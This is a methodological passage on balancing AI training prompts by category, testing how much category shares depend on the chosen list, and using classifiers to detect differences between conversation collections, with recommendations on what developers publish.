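Whatever rule a developer chooses, it is cheap to check how much the result depends on the list, because the check requires no training. The developer labels the same prompts under several lists and calculates each prompt's weight under each one. A separate set of labels records which need each prompt expresses. The share for a need is then

share of need g under list L = sum of w_L(i) over all prompts i with need g

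where w_L(i) is the weight of prompt i. This works even if the list has no category for the need. Religion's share under a list without a religion category is the total weight of the religious prompts scattered among its other categories.

Here are the results for the invented pool under four lists: the original five categories, religion split into three traditions, coding split into six languages, and religion, politics and counseling merged into one category:

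| Need | Original list, balanced | Range over the four lists, balanced | Range with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 14–60% | 38–62% |
| Writing | 20% | 10–33% | 16–30% |
| Politics | 20% | 10–20% | 9–14% |
| Counseling | 20% | 10–20% | 7–12% |
| Religion | 20% | 7–43% | 5–15% |

A developer who reported only the first column would hide that religion's share varies by a factor of six. A wide range means the developer needs a reason for choosing the original list, not that the list is wrong.

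The range is only as informative as the lists used to produce it. Four lists by the same team may all miss the same things, and a developer who wants a narrow range can pick similar lists. It would be better to include at least one list by outsiders and to choose all the lists before seeing the results. If the categories come from clustering, the developer should also repeat the clustering. Jung and colleagues did this when they looked for categories where model rankings differed most from the overall ranking. They ran their pipeline twice for each of six numbers of clusters, and 86 percent of prompts stayed in the same group, either high or low divergence.

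### Scoring the model on a different partition

A developer who balances by topic and then tests by topic could miss a failure that cuts across topics. Scoring the same answers by language, or by the kind of help people want, might reveal it. Jung and colleagues show that dividing results into categories can reveal large differences. One model ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. The ranking for data processing correlated with the overall ranking at only 0.60, compared with above 0.93 for applied engineering.

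The test prompts should preferably also come from a different source. Suh and Chang trained a user model on each of seven collections, and each model predicted held-out conversations from its own collection better than the other six models did. In their tests with simulated users, the same assistant solved between 9.6 and 26.8 percent of the same 100 mathematics problems, depending on which collection the user model was trained on. A developer who trains simulated users on the same pool as the assistant may learn little from the score about how the assistant performs with other people.

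### What matching the category shares leaves out

Two balanced sets with the same category shares can still differ. Suh and Chang tested this by checking whether a classifier could identify which collection a conversation came from. They removed identifying markers and hid the chatbot's replies, so the classifier had to rely mostly on the users' messages. It chose correctly among seven collections 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing.

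They then matched WildChat, LMSYS and ShareGPT in pairs. For each pair, they selected equally large subsets with the same number of conversations in every category of function (what the user wants done), topic, and type of follow-up. They also matched the average number of turns and the total length of the users' messages. A new classifier, trained on the matched subsets, did almost as well as before:

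| Pair | Accuracy before matching | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| WildChat and ShareGPT | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LMSYS and ShareGPT | 83.4% | 77.4% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so between 82 and 92 percent of the classifier's advantage over guessing survived the matching.

Matching on classifier scores instead of categories worked much better. When Suh and Chang chose subsets with the same distribution of scores, most of the difference in categories disappeared too. Between LMSYS and ShareGPT, the distance between the shares for function fell from 13.05 to 1.57 points, close to the 1.27 points that separate random halves of one collection. The scores reflected much of what the categories describe, along with other differences that the categories don't cover.

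So a developer can't assume that two training sets with the same category shares are interchangeable. Two hundred religion prompts from WildChat and 200 from ShareGPT would count the same in a balanced set, but they could teach a model different things. Part of the reason may be that Suh and Chang matched each category's total separately, so the subsets could still combine topics and functions differently. They also used only nine broad categories each for function and topic, and a finer list might explain more of the difference.

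The study doesn't show that the remaining differences matter for an assistant. Some could be harmless habits of phrasing, though capitalization mattered little, since lowercasing all the text barely changed the accuracy. The differences carried over to the user models, and a classifier could trace their simulated conversations to the right collection 63 to 92 percent of the time. All the conversations were in English and came from public collections.

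A developer can use the method to test a list of categories. After balancing the training set, they train a classifier to distinguish it from a fresh sample of real requests with the same category shares. If the classifier succeeds, they read the real requests it identified most confidently, which may point to a missing category. Across the 21 pairs of collections, a user model trained on one collection did worse on the other when the two were easier to tell apart, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for two base models. High classifier accuracy is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but the developer still has to check whether the difference affects the answers.

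### Reading the residual category and publishing the list

Broad lists still leave many conversations without a clear category. In the three collections that Suh and Chang labeled, 9 to 11 percent of conversations included something under "Other Topics", and 10 to 13 percent included a message with no clear task.

A developer can't tell what is in a residual category from its size, so somebody has to read a sample. If 300 random prompts from the category include none about religion, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that religion makes up less than 1 percent of it. The developer can also label the residual prompts with a second list. If many of them land in one category of that list, the first list probably lacks a category it needs.

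Outsiders can run these checks only if the developer publishes enough information. For each category, that means:

- the definition, some example prompts, and the rule for requests that fit two categories
- the number of prompts in the pool and in the training set, and how often the average prompt appears
- the classifier's error rates, with the number of prompts that people checked
- the source and dates of the prompts

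A reader who has only the counts can calculate the weight per prompt and see what merging two categories would do. To test splitting a category, the reader also needs counts for its subcategories, and to test an unrelated list of categories, the reader needs the prompts or a public sample of them. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, because users' prompts are confidential and a detailed list of harms could help people evade safeguards. Those reasons seldom apply to the definitions and totals for ordinary subjects such as religion and coding. Some public exercises have already released more than definitions and totals. Huang and colleagues released their participants' anonymized statements and votes, and OpenAI released the prompts and criteria from CoVal.
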